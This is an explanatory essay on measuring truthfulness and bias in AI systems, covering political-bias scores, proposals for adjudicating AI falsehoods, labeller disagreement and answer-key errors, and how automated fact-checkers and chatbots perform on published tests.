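On Anthropic's main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may score differently. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than its earlier models. On its scale from 0 to 1, the worst average was 0.138. Emotionally charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

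As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of Anthropic's pairs of answers, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. But two models could agree because they share a political slant. They also applied different criteria. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

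A greater limitation is that an even-handed answer isn't necessarily a true one. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong. If the evidence on a topic favours one side, an accurate model could lose marks for reflecting that. OpenAI partly avoids this by penalising one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", but in this test OpenAI itself decides which viewpoints are legitimate, through its instructions and its own model. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

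Users could be the judges instead. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt could make many of the models seem more neutral and trustworthy. Users' judgments are useful to a company that wants wide trust, but they can't show which answers were accurate, because people may see a slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

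### Whether values turn truth detectors into recommenders

Adrian Yee argues in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation* (2025) that systems for detecting misinformation inevitably depend on values of this kind. In Yee's view, people judge something to be misinformation relative to what their community wants from information. These standards change, so a model trained on old judgements gradually stops fitting new ones. Of three possible remedies, Yee rejects larger fixed training sets as inadequate and engineering society to suit the model as unethical, which leaves continual sampling of fresh judgements. But it is hard to write code that keeps up with changing values, and Yee concludes that such models are at most a kind of recommender system, not "literal truth detectors".

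One reply is that values can determine when a system raises a flag without determining what is true. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, m the cost of missing a false claim, and c the cost of flagging a true one. Flagging has the lower expected cost when:

> p > c / (c + m)

A health agency might think that missing a false claim is four times as bad as flagging a true one, and so flag any claim whose probability of being false is above 0.2. A newspaper that worried more about false accusations might reverse that ratio and set its threshold at 0.8. The agency would then flag a claim with a 0.5 probability of being false and the newspaper would not, even if they agreed completely about the evidence. The system could also report the 0.5 and let each user choose a threshold. Richard Jeffrey made a similar proposal about scientists in 1956, in reply to Richard Rudner's argument that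 scientists have to make value judgements when they accept hypotheses. Rudner had already pointed out that someone must still decide whether the evidence for "0.5" is good enough.

Yee could rightly add that values also affect which claims a system checks, which sources it trusts and what counts as misinformation. Values matter much more for the label "misinformation", which can cover true but misleading posts and is often reserved for falsehoods that do harm, than for a claim such as "recorded offences rose by 12%". A film recommender succeeds if its users like the films, but a system that approved a wrong crime figure would be mistaken even if everyone in the community was happy with it. Yee's conclusion therefore seems correct for many labels that platforms use but too strong for claims with a definite factual meaning.

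### Institutions to judge AI falsehoods

An independent body might be better placed to settle a contested claim if the developer, buyer and users all have a stake in the verdict. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes two kinds of body. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged AI statements, and certification bodies would assess whether systems were reliably truthful. Either industry or government could set the standards.

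The test would be whether a system had produced a "negligent falsehood", a statement that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false, so the standard would become stricter as systems improved. Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty, which requires only that a system say what it believes. Honesty is harder to check, because it is unclear what an AI system believes. An honesty rule could also backfire where falsehoods were profitable, because a system could comply by coming to believe them.

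It is often hard to establish that a claim is false. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that people still debate many claims and have changed their minds about others, so any working notion of truth is provisional. Earlier, Evans and colleagues had aimed the standard at egregious untruths, wanted AI systems to remain free to propose unconventional theories, and advised adjudicators not to rely heavily on precedent. A contested claim would then seldom count as a negligent falsehood. An adjudicator could rule against a chatbot for saying that 22,400 offences is double 20,000, but should not rule on whether the mayor's cuts were heartless.

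Five years later, nobody seems to have set up an independent body of either kind with general authority over AI statements. Laboratories write and grade their own tests. X's Community Notes lets users attach corrections to individual posts, but it doesn't certify AI systems. The GSA clause comes closest in some ways, since "reasonable efforts" resembles a negligence standard and the government can test models for truthfulness. But the standard applies to how much care a contractor took, not to whether a particular statement was negligent, and the government both buys the models and judges compliance.

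Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture whoever judged truthfulness and use the position for propaganda or censorship. The federal rules carry some of this risk because the government can add its own test criteria. The rules apply only to what the government buys, and the executive order says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But a company that sells much the same model to everyone might adjust it for all its users to keep a federal contract.

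## Building the answer key: human labels and their disagreements

With no independent body to rule on what AI systems say, deciding which claims are true falls mostly to the people who label them for training and testing. They usually make an answer key in three steps. Someone writes guidelines that define each label, two or more labellers apply the guidelines separately, and an adjudicator settles their disagreements.

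Labelling guidelines can affect a label as much as the evidence does. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots answer questions about the news, had labellers mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it. They marked all other claims true, including ambiguous ones. Under this rule, labellers would mark both "it landed heads" and "it landed tails" true for the coin in the drain.

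A system's accuracy is then the share of claims on which it gives the same label as the key. If the key is wrong about a claim, the system earns the point only by repeating the mistake. So the score measures agreement with the people who labeled the claims, following the instructions they were given. It is good evidence of how often the system is right only if those people were judging whether the claims were true and were usually right.

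### What labellers mean by "true"

Some labellers may be judging something other than whether a claim matches the facts. Reuter and Brun (2022), in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, gave 91 people one of two short stories. In the first, Jill told Robert she would go to a party, so he says she is there, but she has changed her plans and isn't. In the second, Maria says she has a certain Rolex in her safe, not knowing that a burglar has taken it. Asked whether the speaker's answer was true or false, 59.6% of those who read the first story called Robert's true, and 56.8% of those who read the second called Maria's true.

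Another group read stories in which the speaker forgets something and is right by luck. In one, Robert forgets that Jill said she would stay at home and says she is at the party, and she is. In line with the facts, 65.2% called his statement true. In another, Maria forgets that she ever bought the watch, and the burglary makes her denial correct, but only 35.4% called it true.

Reuter and Brun concluded that "true" is probably ambiguous in everyday English, meaning either that a statement matches reality or that it fits what the speaker had reason to believe. But people who called Maria's answer true may have meant only that she was being truthful. To test this, Reuter and Brun first asked some participants whether Maria had answered to the best of her knowledge. Everyone said yes, and 51.1% then called her answer true, compared with 71.1% of those who weren't asked this first. The drop could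 be due to chance (p = 0.085). If it is real, taking "true" to mean "truthful" explains some of the answers but not all of them.

Huber, Künstle and Reuter report in *Tracing Truth Through Conceptual Scaling* that Reuter later found a similar split in German and Mandarin. When they asked people to list features of truth, about 70% mentioned honesty and only about 40% mentioned facts or reality. They then asked 194 people to make 97 choices each about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The words were "truth", two words linked to correspondence ("fact" and "reality"), two linked to coherence, and two linked to authenticity ("honesty" and "transparency"). From each person's choices, a program drew a map with similar words close together, and compared it with the maps that a firm believer in each theory would produce. The participants' maps fitted correspondence best, then authenticity,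 then coherence.

That paper appears to be an early version of a study published in the journal *Cognition* in 2026. *The Surprising Divide Over What Counts as True*, an article in the American magazine Reason, reports that 55% of the participants in the published study had maps closest to correspondence. Three months later, 128 of them read a version of the party story, and 68 (53%) called the speaker's answer false. A person's map modestly predicted their answer. The article concludes that only a bare majority of people define truth by the facts.

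This conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on the question's wording. Ricciardi and Reuter compared six wordings in *Truth and Perspective*, using the party story and a similar one. All 435 people in their analysis had correctly answered a separate question about where the missing person was.

| Question | Answered "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90.5% |
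| Has Maria said the truth? | 73.9% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 40.6% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40.3% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 16.9% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3.0% |

Nearly everyone answers according to the facts when asked about a claim itself, but people disagree when the question mentions the person who made the claim.

### Whether the word has two meanings

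In *One "True" Meaning*, Mankowitz (2024) applies several tests for ambiguity and finds no clear linguistic evidence that "true" has more than one meaning. One test is whether a person can affirm and deny the same sentence without contradiction. Someone pointing at the side of a river can consistently say "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" because "bank" has two meanings, but the same sentence with "mammal" is a contradiction. If "true" had two meanings, "Maria's answer was true, but it wasn't true" should also have a consistent reading, yet most English speakers would probably find it puzzling.

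Mankowitz also objects to Reuter and Brun's reasoning. They expected a clear majority for one answer if either theory matched ordinary usage. Because they found roughly even splits, they inferred that the word "true" was ambiguous. But participants confused by the task could also have produced an even split.

Ricciardi and Reuter correctly predicted which kinds of question would get the most "yes" answers, which makes confusion a less likely explanation. But their results don't show that "true" has two meanings. They discuss three other explanations: that "true" always involves a hidden reference to somebody's information, that people silently add "as far as she knew", and that people hear "true" as "truthful". The last two seem simplest, since they need no new meaning for the word.

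People who build answer keys don't have to settle this. They can ask "Is it true that the police budget fell?" instead of "Is the mayor's statement true?" Hiding who made the claim may also help. *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, by Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people reached opposite verdicts depending on whether the source meant to deceive or to inform, even though they knew exactly how accurate the statement was. But labellers sometimes need the context to work out what a sentence claims. One solution is for one person to read the original post and write out the claim, and for others to label only the written claim.

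### Kappa and the ceiling on accuracy

Labellers who agree on what "true" means can still make mistakes. Builders usually can't count these directly, so they measure how often labellers agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each call 50 of 100 claims true, and they agree on 80. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each had called 90 of the claims true, they would have agreed on about 82 by chance. Agreeing on 80 would then be slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of about −0.11.

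With some assumptions, we can also estimate how often the labellers are right. Suppose that half the claims are true, that each labeller has the same probability a of being right about any claim, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

> a² + (1 − a)² = 0.8

This gives a = 0.887. A perfect machine scored against one of these labellers would therefore appear to be 88.7% accurate. A machine that scored 95% would have to be repeating some of the labeller's mistakes. (The equation has a second solution, 0.113, in which both labellers are nearly always wrong. Agreement alone can't rule this out.)

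The weakest assumption is that the errors are independent. Labellers often read the same websites and believe the same myths. Suppose that both labellers get 15 claims wrong because of a common myth, and that each also makes 10 mistakes that the other doesn't. They still agree on 80 claims. Compare a perfect machine with one that believes the myth but makes no other mistakes:

| Number of claims | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Perfect machine | Machine that believes the myth |
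| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 15 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Total right | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 |
| Total matching labeller 1 | | 80 | 75 | 90 |

Scored against labeller 1, the machine that believes the myth gets 90% and the perfect machine gets 75%.

Adjudication helps with independent errors. If a third labeller who is also right 88.7% of the time settles the 20 disputed claims in the first example, the finished key will be right about 96.5% of the time. But an adjudicator never sees the 15 claims about the myth, because nobody disputes them.

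### How often experts agree

Wilde and colleagues recruited journalists, policy specialists and former officials to write the NewsBench guidelines, and specialists with fact-checking experience to label the claims. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. On the final test sets, agreement among experts was 0.83 on the type of source a chatbot cited and 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, but only 0.39 on whether claims were true.

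Experts agreed more about neutrality than about truth, partly because the neutrality labellers followed a detailed flowchart with different rules for different types of question. Those judging truth had to decide for themselves how strictly to read each claim, and Wilde and colleagues found that this caused most of the disagreement. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts can find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they add up to "most". A flowchart could make experts more consistent about such claims too, for instance by defining "most" as more than half of UN members, but it would do so by choosing what the claims mean.

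Professional fact-checkers also disagree often. In Renault, Mosleh and Rand's study of X, some versions of Grok agreed with fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Even a machine more accurate than the fact-checkers would be unlikely to agree with them much more often than that.

Wilde and colleagues also built an AI judge to apply their guidelines to far more claims than experts could label. Its macro F1, which averages its performance on true and false claims and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had labelled false and the experts had labelled true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or had found a real problem. For example, one claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Including the claims that the experts had also labelled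 false, about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

So some of the judge's apparent errors were errors in the key, and 0.69 probably understates the judge's accuracy. It is hard to say by how much, because the review covered only one kind of disagreement and counted ambiguous claims in the judge's favour, although the guidelines say to label them "true". The judge's verdicts on those claims were reasonable but broke the rule it was supposed to follow.

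### Mistakes in published answer keys

Researchers often reuse a published key for years, so its mistakes can affect many later results. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in 1,749 items from 14 published tests. Each item pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement, not whether the statement is true.

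Seo and colleagues had four language models label every item. They picked out the cases where at least one model contradicted the key and three AI judges found its reasoning sound. That left 344 items for people to inspect:

| Result of inspection | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The key was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

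The first two figures are minimums, because nobody inspected the other 1,405 items. Seo and colleagues had already removed about 42% of their original collection because the statements were too unclear to check. One example was "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" was. Even the inspectors, five of the paper's authors, agreed with each other only 52.4% of the time in the first round.

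The labels for many of the ambiguous items depended on how much the labeller knew or was willing to infer. In one item, a labeller could accept the statement only if they knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for the football club Manchester United.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the systems. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. OpenAI's o1, a much larger general-purpose model, rose from third to second. MiniCheck led o1 by 73.4 to 72.7 before the corrections and trailed it by 81.2 to 85.4 afterwards. Newer models have since replaced most of these systems, but an answer key with this many errors could still reverse a lead of less than one point.

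The method may explain some of MiniCheck's fall. People inspected a label only if a general-purpose language model had disagreed with it, so every correction brought the key closer to the answers of at least one such model. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that did the checking from the ranking, but the remaining general-purpose models may well make similar judgements. Inspecting a random sample of the other 1,405 items would show how much this mattered.

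### When models write the key

Language models now do some of the labelling. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) built a test from 800 claims that reviewers had made about papers submitted to two AI conferences. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled every claim, and a person arbitrated the roughly 40% on which they disagreed. Factual claims needed arbitration slightly more often than subjective ones (41.4% compared with 38.2%).

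Two people with training in computer science then labelled 300 of the claims by hand, with a kappa of about 0.96. The arbitrated key matched their agreed labels 90.3% of the time. People can be very consistent when they have detailed guidelines, and having the labels "Partially Supported" and "Not Determined" probably helped.

But consistent labels can still measure something other than whether a claim is true. The models produced this key by reading the discussion between reviewers and authors, and labelled each claim by whether the authors accepted, corrected or disputed it. Authors who want their paper accepted may concede a point that is wrong. The same two models also made a second key by reading only the paper, again with a person settling disagreements. The two keys gave the same label to just 175 of the 800 claims. Chance alone would have produced about 163 matches, given how often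 each key used each label.

The choice of key therefore greatly affected the scores. In one set-up, OpenAI's o4-mini was 24% accurate against the key based on the discussion and 51% against the key based on the paper. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how well the model judged whether the paper supports what the reviewer said.

### One label or the whole spread

Adjudication turns several opinions into one label. In 2015 the computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that this throws away useful information, because disagreement often shows that an item is unclear or that the available labels don't fit it. They considered it a myth that every item has a single correct label, and urged researchers to keep the full spread of answers.

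Suppose ten people label the claim that crime in Westbrook doubled. Six label it "false", and four label it "true" because they take "crime" to mean robbery and accept a 95% rise as doubling. The label in an adjudicated key would probably be "false". A system that was certain the claim was false would score perfectly against that key, while a system that gave "false" a probability of 0.6 would score better against the distribution of the ten labels. The second system is more useful to someone who wants to know how readers will interpret the claim, and the first is better for someone who has already specified that "crime" means all recorded offences.

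Estimating the spread of opinion takes more labellers, and even ten give only a rough estimate. If the wider population were evenly divided, six or more of the ten would still say "false" about 38% of the time. The result also depends on whom the builders ask, as it does in an opinion survey.

Like a survey, the spread also leaves out people's reasons, which is a more serious problem. The same six-to-four split could occur because four labellers misread the table of offences, and their mistake wouldn't make the claim 40% true. Aroyo and Welty are right that disagreement carries information, but we can't tell from the numbers alone what it is.

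Seo and colleagues corrected the clear mistakes in the labels and moved the ambiguous items into a separate test. This makes the main scores easier to interpret, but a high score is little evidence of how well a system handles unclear claims, which users also ask about. On the ambiguous items, the nine systems had macro F1 scores between 7.5 and 30.9 out of 100. These low scores are hard to interpret, because an item could enter the ambiguous set only if a model's answer had already differed from its label.

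It is probably best to keep each labeller's answer with a short reason for it. Wilde and colleagues recorded their experts' reasoning, and so found that most disagreements were about strictness rather than facts. With reasons, an adjudicator can correct a labeller who misread a table, or split a claim in two when labellers understood it differently. For disputes about values or taste, where relativists think no single label could be right for everyone, the adjudicator can leave the differing labels as they are.

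## Reaching a verdict from evidence

Builders who have settled on a claim, a set of labels and an answer key still need a system that can find evidence and draw the right conclusion from it. Most automated fact-checkers work in four steps:

1. Retrieve documents that look relevant to the claim.
2. Judge whether each document supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.
3. Resolve any conflicts between the documents.
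4. Issue a verdict.

The simplest way to retrieve documents is to look for words they share with the claim, giving more weight to rare words. A search for "crime in Westbrook" would rank a page that mentions Westbrook above one that only mentions crime. Other systems compare meanings, which lets a claim about "crime" match a page about "offences". For the later steps, many systems give a language model the claim and all the retrieved documents, and the model outputs a label. Some let the model search again if its confidence is low.

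### Checking the post about the mayor

Suppose a checker has written out two claims from the post about Mayor Reed: that recorded crime in Westbrook doubled, and that the police budget fell in real terms. A search finds six documents:

| Document | Content | "Crime doubled" | "The budget fell in real terms" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City crime statistics | Recorded offences rose from 20,000 to 22,400 | Refutes | Neither |
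| City accounts | The police budget rose from 100 million to 102 million | Neither | Neither |
| Official price index | Prices rose 5% | Neither | Neither |
| Police union statement | "The mayor's real-terms cuts have doubled crime" | Supports | Supports |
| Two news sites | Both repeat the union's statement | Support | Support |

On crime, three documents support the claim and one refutes it. The city's count is much better evidence than the other three, because the union gave no figures and the news sites added nothing to its statement. The right verdict is "refuted", so a system that went with the majority would be wrong.

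The accounts and the price index support the budget claim only when read together, because 102 million now buys only what about 97 million bought before. A system that judged each document separately would miss this. It would still reach the right verdict, but only by trusting the union.

The post also suggests that the cut caused the crime. To check that, the system would need another search, for crime figures from similar cities.

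### How "supported" differs from "true"

A label such as "supported" describes how a claim relates to the text the system found. If the search had missed the city's crime statistics, every document it found that mentioned the level of crime would have supported the claim that crime had doubled, and the claim would still have been false.

Missing evidence can also make a true claim look false. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* gives the example of a claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The claim was correct, but the system rejected it because the snippet it retrieved was about a different arm of the trial, where the figure was 70%.

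A document can be right when someone writes it and wrong a year later. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current. Choosing the newest page doesn't always solve this, because a new page may repeat an old figure.

Copied sources create a different problem. A hundred websites that repeat the union's statement are no better evidence than the statement itself, but they can fill the search results. State-backed propaganda outlets also increasingly imitate legitimate media, according to Lawfare, so a system can't safely trust a page just because it reads like news. Weighting sources by their reliability helps only if the system can also tell which of them are independent.

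"Not Enough Information" is often the right label for a claim that nobody has written about, such as the one about the coin in the drain, but a lack of reports is sometimes evidence that a claim is false. If someone claims that the mayor of a large city resigned yesterday and no newspaper mentions it, the claim is probably false. If someone claims that a small shop closed yesterday, the lack of coverage is very weak evidence. A system therefore has to judge how likely it is that someone would have reported the event if it had happened.

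The word "supports" can itself be unclear. The labelling instructions for ClimateFEVER, a collection of climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia, don't specify whether evidence must entail a claim to support it or only be consistent with it. For example, "Crime rose in Westbrook" is consistent with the claim that crime doubled there, but doesn't entail it.

### How much depends on retrieval

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, from August 2026, compared several systems on four collections of claims. AVeriTeC has claims from fact-checking websites, SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, and ClimateCheck has social media posts to check against about 394,000 scientific abstracts. ClimateFEVER was the fourth. Some of the accuracy figures were:

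| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple word-based classifier, no evidence | 55% | 43% | 60% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no evidence | 64% | 47% | 54% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with retrieved evidence | 71% | 47% | 35% | 44% |
| SANCTUARY, with its own retrieval | 71% | 70% | 37% | 45% |

SANCTUARY came second in a 2025 fact-checking competition, but on ClimateCheck it did much worse than a classifier that saw only the wording of the posts. The posts use slang and hashtags that rarely appear in scientific abstracts, so searches often returned irrelevant documents, which made the verdicts worse. The classifier had learned which words tend to go with which label in that collection, without checking any facts, so it would be little help with posts from somewhere else.

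To find out how much retrieval mattered, the evaluation also gave the Llama models the evidence that human annotators had chosen. Their accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. It then repeated the test on small samples with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model:

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
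| Documents from one word-based search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Documents from up to two searches | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Evidence chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Surprisingly, a strong model did much worse with documents than without any. One likely reason is that the labels describe the evidence. If a search returned irrelevant pages, "Not Enough Information" described them correctly, but the answer key would count that label as a mistake because the annotators had seen better pages. A model that ignored the pages and relied on its memory would have scored higher.

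The 81% without evidence is probably a poor predictor of how the model would judge new claims, because the AVeriTeC claims came from published fact-checks, which the model may have read in training. This would also explain why the annotators' evidence added only four correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck.

The evaluation concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck, even for a frontier model, which seems right for the systems it tested. But the searches in the Claude test only matched words, so a chatbot with a modern search engine would probably find better pages. Nobody has yet picked out the right evidence for a new claim, so the scores with annotators' evidence are closer to an upper limit on performance than to a forecast of it.

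### Conflicting evidence

AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER have a fourth label, for claims on which the evidence conflicts. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* measured performance on each label with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the claims that should have the label and rarely gives it to others. For the conflict label on AVeriTeC, random guessing scored 0.14, and the best system, a small model that received no evidence, scored 0.22. Llama 3.1 70B with retrieved documents scored 0 for this label on both collections.

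Part of the problem is that AVeriTeC uses one label for both conflicting evidence and claims that cherry-pick from evidence. The mayor's post might deserve the label for quoting only robbery figures, even if all the sources agreed on the numbers. The evaluation's error analysis found a claim about a company's lobbying that the answer key labeled "conflicting" although the evidence gave only one side.

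*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conflict between sources from conflict between the verdicts on different parts of a claim. Its example is a post saying that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. The sources conflict about what the study found, because a popular headline presents it as vindicating opponents of the vaccines, while the journal that published it says it shows no causal link. The verdicts also conflict, because evidence may support the claim that deaths rose and refute the claim that vaccines were the cause.

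Their system, also called CoVer, works like this:

1. Put all the evidence into a common format, keeping details such as where each item came from.
2. Have a language model decide whether each item supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant.
3. In the same call, have the model score the item from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim, how well its details match, how reliable its source is and how much factual content it has. The item's quality is the average of the four.
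4. Add up the quality scores on each side. The side with the higher total wins, and a tie goes to "refuted".
5. Ask the model whether the better evidence on the winning side entails the claim. If it doesn't, the verdict is "refuted".
6. If the verdict so far is "supported", check that the evidence does more than quote the claim or report a rumour.

Suppose the model gives the Westbrook crime statistics a quality of 0.9, the union's statement 0.6 and each news site 0.4. The supporting side then wins by 1.4 to 0.9, because the copies add to the total. The later steps could still correct the verdict, but only if the model detects that none of the three supporting documents is backed by figures.

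The fifth step is questionable as an account of truth because it labels a claim "refuted" when the evidence is insufficient. For the coin in the drain, CoVer would label both "it landed heads" and "it landed tails" as refuted.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoVer on 33,686 posts from X on which contributors to Community Notes had disagreed. It judged 86.0% of them correctly, but calling every post "refuted" would have been correct for 81.5%. CoVer recognised only 31% of the supported posts. Its macro F1 score, which gives both labels equal weight, was 68.0 out of 100, compared with 73.4 for Confact, an earlier system that uses information about each outlet's credibility and bias. CoVer did better than Confact on most of the other collections.

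The labels are based on users' ratings of the notes, and they don't always concern truth. Researchers who examined some of the disagreements by hand found that in 33% of cases the opposing note argued only that the post didn't need a correction, for instance because it was satire. Three trained annotators agreed with 94.2% of the labels in a sample of 500, but they had read the same notes.

When a claim gives an unsupported cause for a real event, CoVer sometimes treats evidence of the event as support for the whole claim. This error matters for the mayor's post. CoVer ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model might well make the mistake less often.

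### Language models without documents

A language model can also give a verdict from memory. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, gave five models 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and asked them to label each one "true", "false" or "no verdict".

GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was 63.8% accurate and gave no verdict on only 10%. The accuracy figures cover only the claims that each model judged. Over all the claims, the results were roughly:

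| Model | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 32% | 10% |

Which model is better depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A newspaper that publishes the verdicts would prefer GPT-4o, since a person can check the other 43%, but someone who needs a guess about every claim would prefer Llama.

All five models did worse on claims stated as facts (64.8% correct for GPT-4o) than on claims expressed as opinions (78.8%). The opinions had passed a filter for verifiable claims, so many were probably factual claims in opinionated language. For GPT-3.5, the gap remained when Saju and colleagues accounted for a claim's age, language and original rating. They suggest that the models relied on tone and plausibility instead of knowledge.

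Another result fits the explanation that the model was judging by style. GPT-4o correctly judged 80.5% of claims made after its training data ended, compared with 72.6% of earlier ones. It could hardly have remembered the later claims unless OpenAI had added newer data. But the later claims may also have been easier, so this isn't strong evidence.

Performance also varied greatly by language. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 12.5% of the Dutch claims and 49.9% of the Serbian ones, which is no better than chance. These models are old and the percentages will have changed, but a system with a good average across many languages could still be useless in one of them.

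### Why tests of chatbots seem to disagree

Results from published tests of chatbot reliability vary widely. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in September that ten leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news topics, up from 18% a year earlier.

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a new test and got a much better result. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. The chatbots mostly pushed back against the falsehoods, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The AI summaries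 at the top of search results did less well, but still pushed back in a majority of cases.

Both results can be right. The tests were a year apart and used different questions, and the chatbots changed between them. State propaganda may also be easier to handle than other falsehoods in the news, because journalists and researchers watch for it and publish corrections that a chatbot can find.

For its benchmark, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The results were mixed. None of the chatbots repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, and many answers were accurate, but several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. For example, "Prescriptions are free" would be true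 in Scotland but would mislead most working-age adults in England about their entitlements.

Repeating the questions daily was a good idea, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. A test that asks each question once could easily overestimate or underestimate how well the chatbot usually performs.

In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation before and after Full Fact published fact-checks of the claims. Before publication, there may have been little reliable text for a chatbot to find. Afterwards, there was at least one relevant page, so the chatbots either failed to find it or failed to use it properly.

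A chatbot's measured error rate also depends on whether answers or individual claims are scored. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of chatbot answers to questions about the news contained at least one factual error, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Because a long answer makes many claims, a low error rate per claim can still produce a high error rate per answer. If each answer made ten claims, and each claim independently had a 96.5% chance of being right, then 0.965¹⁰, or about 70%, of the answers would contain no errors. It would then be accurate to report either that 96.5% of the chatbot's claims were correct or that about 30% of its answers contained an error.

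Some researchers measure people's beliefs instead of the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. The UK's AI Security Institute had people research political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Afterwards, both groups believed more true statements and fewer false ones, and they improved by about the same amount. The chatbot could still have made errors fairly often, because an answer with one wrong date can leave a reader better informed overall, and people also make mistakes when they search for themselves.

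### A start-up's true-or-false product

Good test scores don't guarantee that anyone will accept a system's verdicts. Kavtaradze (2024), in *Challenges of Automating Fact-Checking*, studied a start-up, given the pseudonym "X", that tried to build an "AI editor" to label claims true or false. The company began with high hopes for AI, but its product had problems with accuracy, and the news industry was slow to adopt it. Kavtaradze lists these obstacles:

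- It was hard to pin down what counted as a claim to truth.
- Two labels were too rigid.
- There was too little data.
- The algorithms had deficiencies.
- The results weren't transparent enough.
- The tool didn't fit well with how the industry worked.

Later models have largely solved the shortage of training data, because builders no longer need thousands of labelled examples to start. The algorithms are also far better than the ones most start-ups had a few years ago. Given good evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 87% on the AVeriTeC sample without task-specific training, but evidence is still scarce for new claims and in many languages.

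Builders no longer have to limit a system to two labels. A modern model can write that crime rose 12%, that robberies nearly doubled and that the budget fell only after adjustment for inflation. Verdicts are also more transparent now that chatbots can cite their sources, though Full Fact found that they did so inconsistently. The cited page may also not support the sentence.

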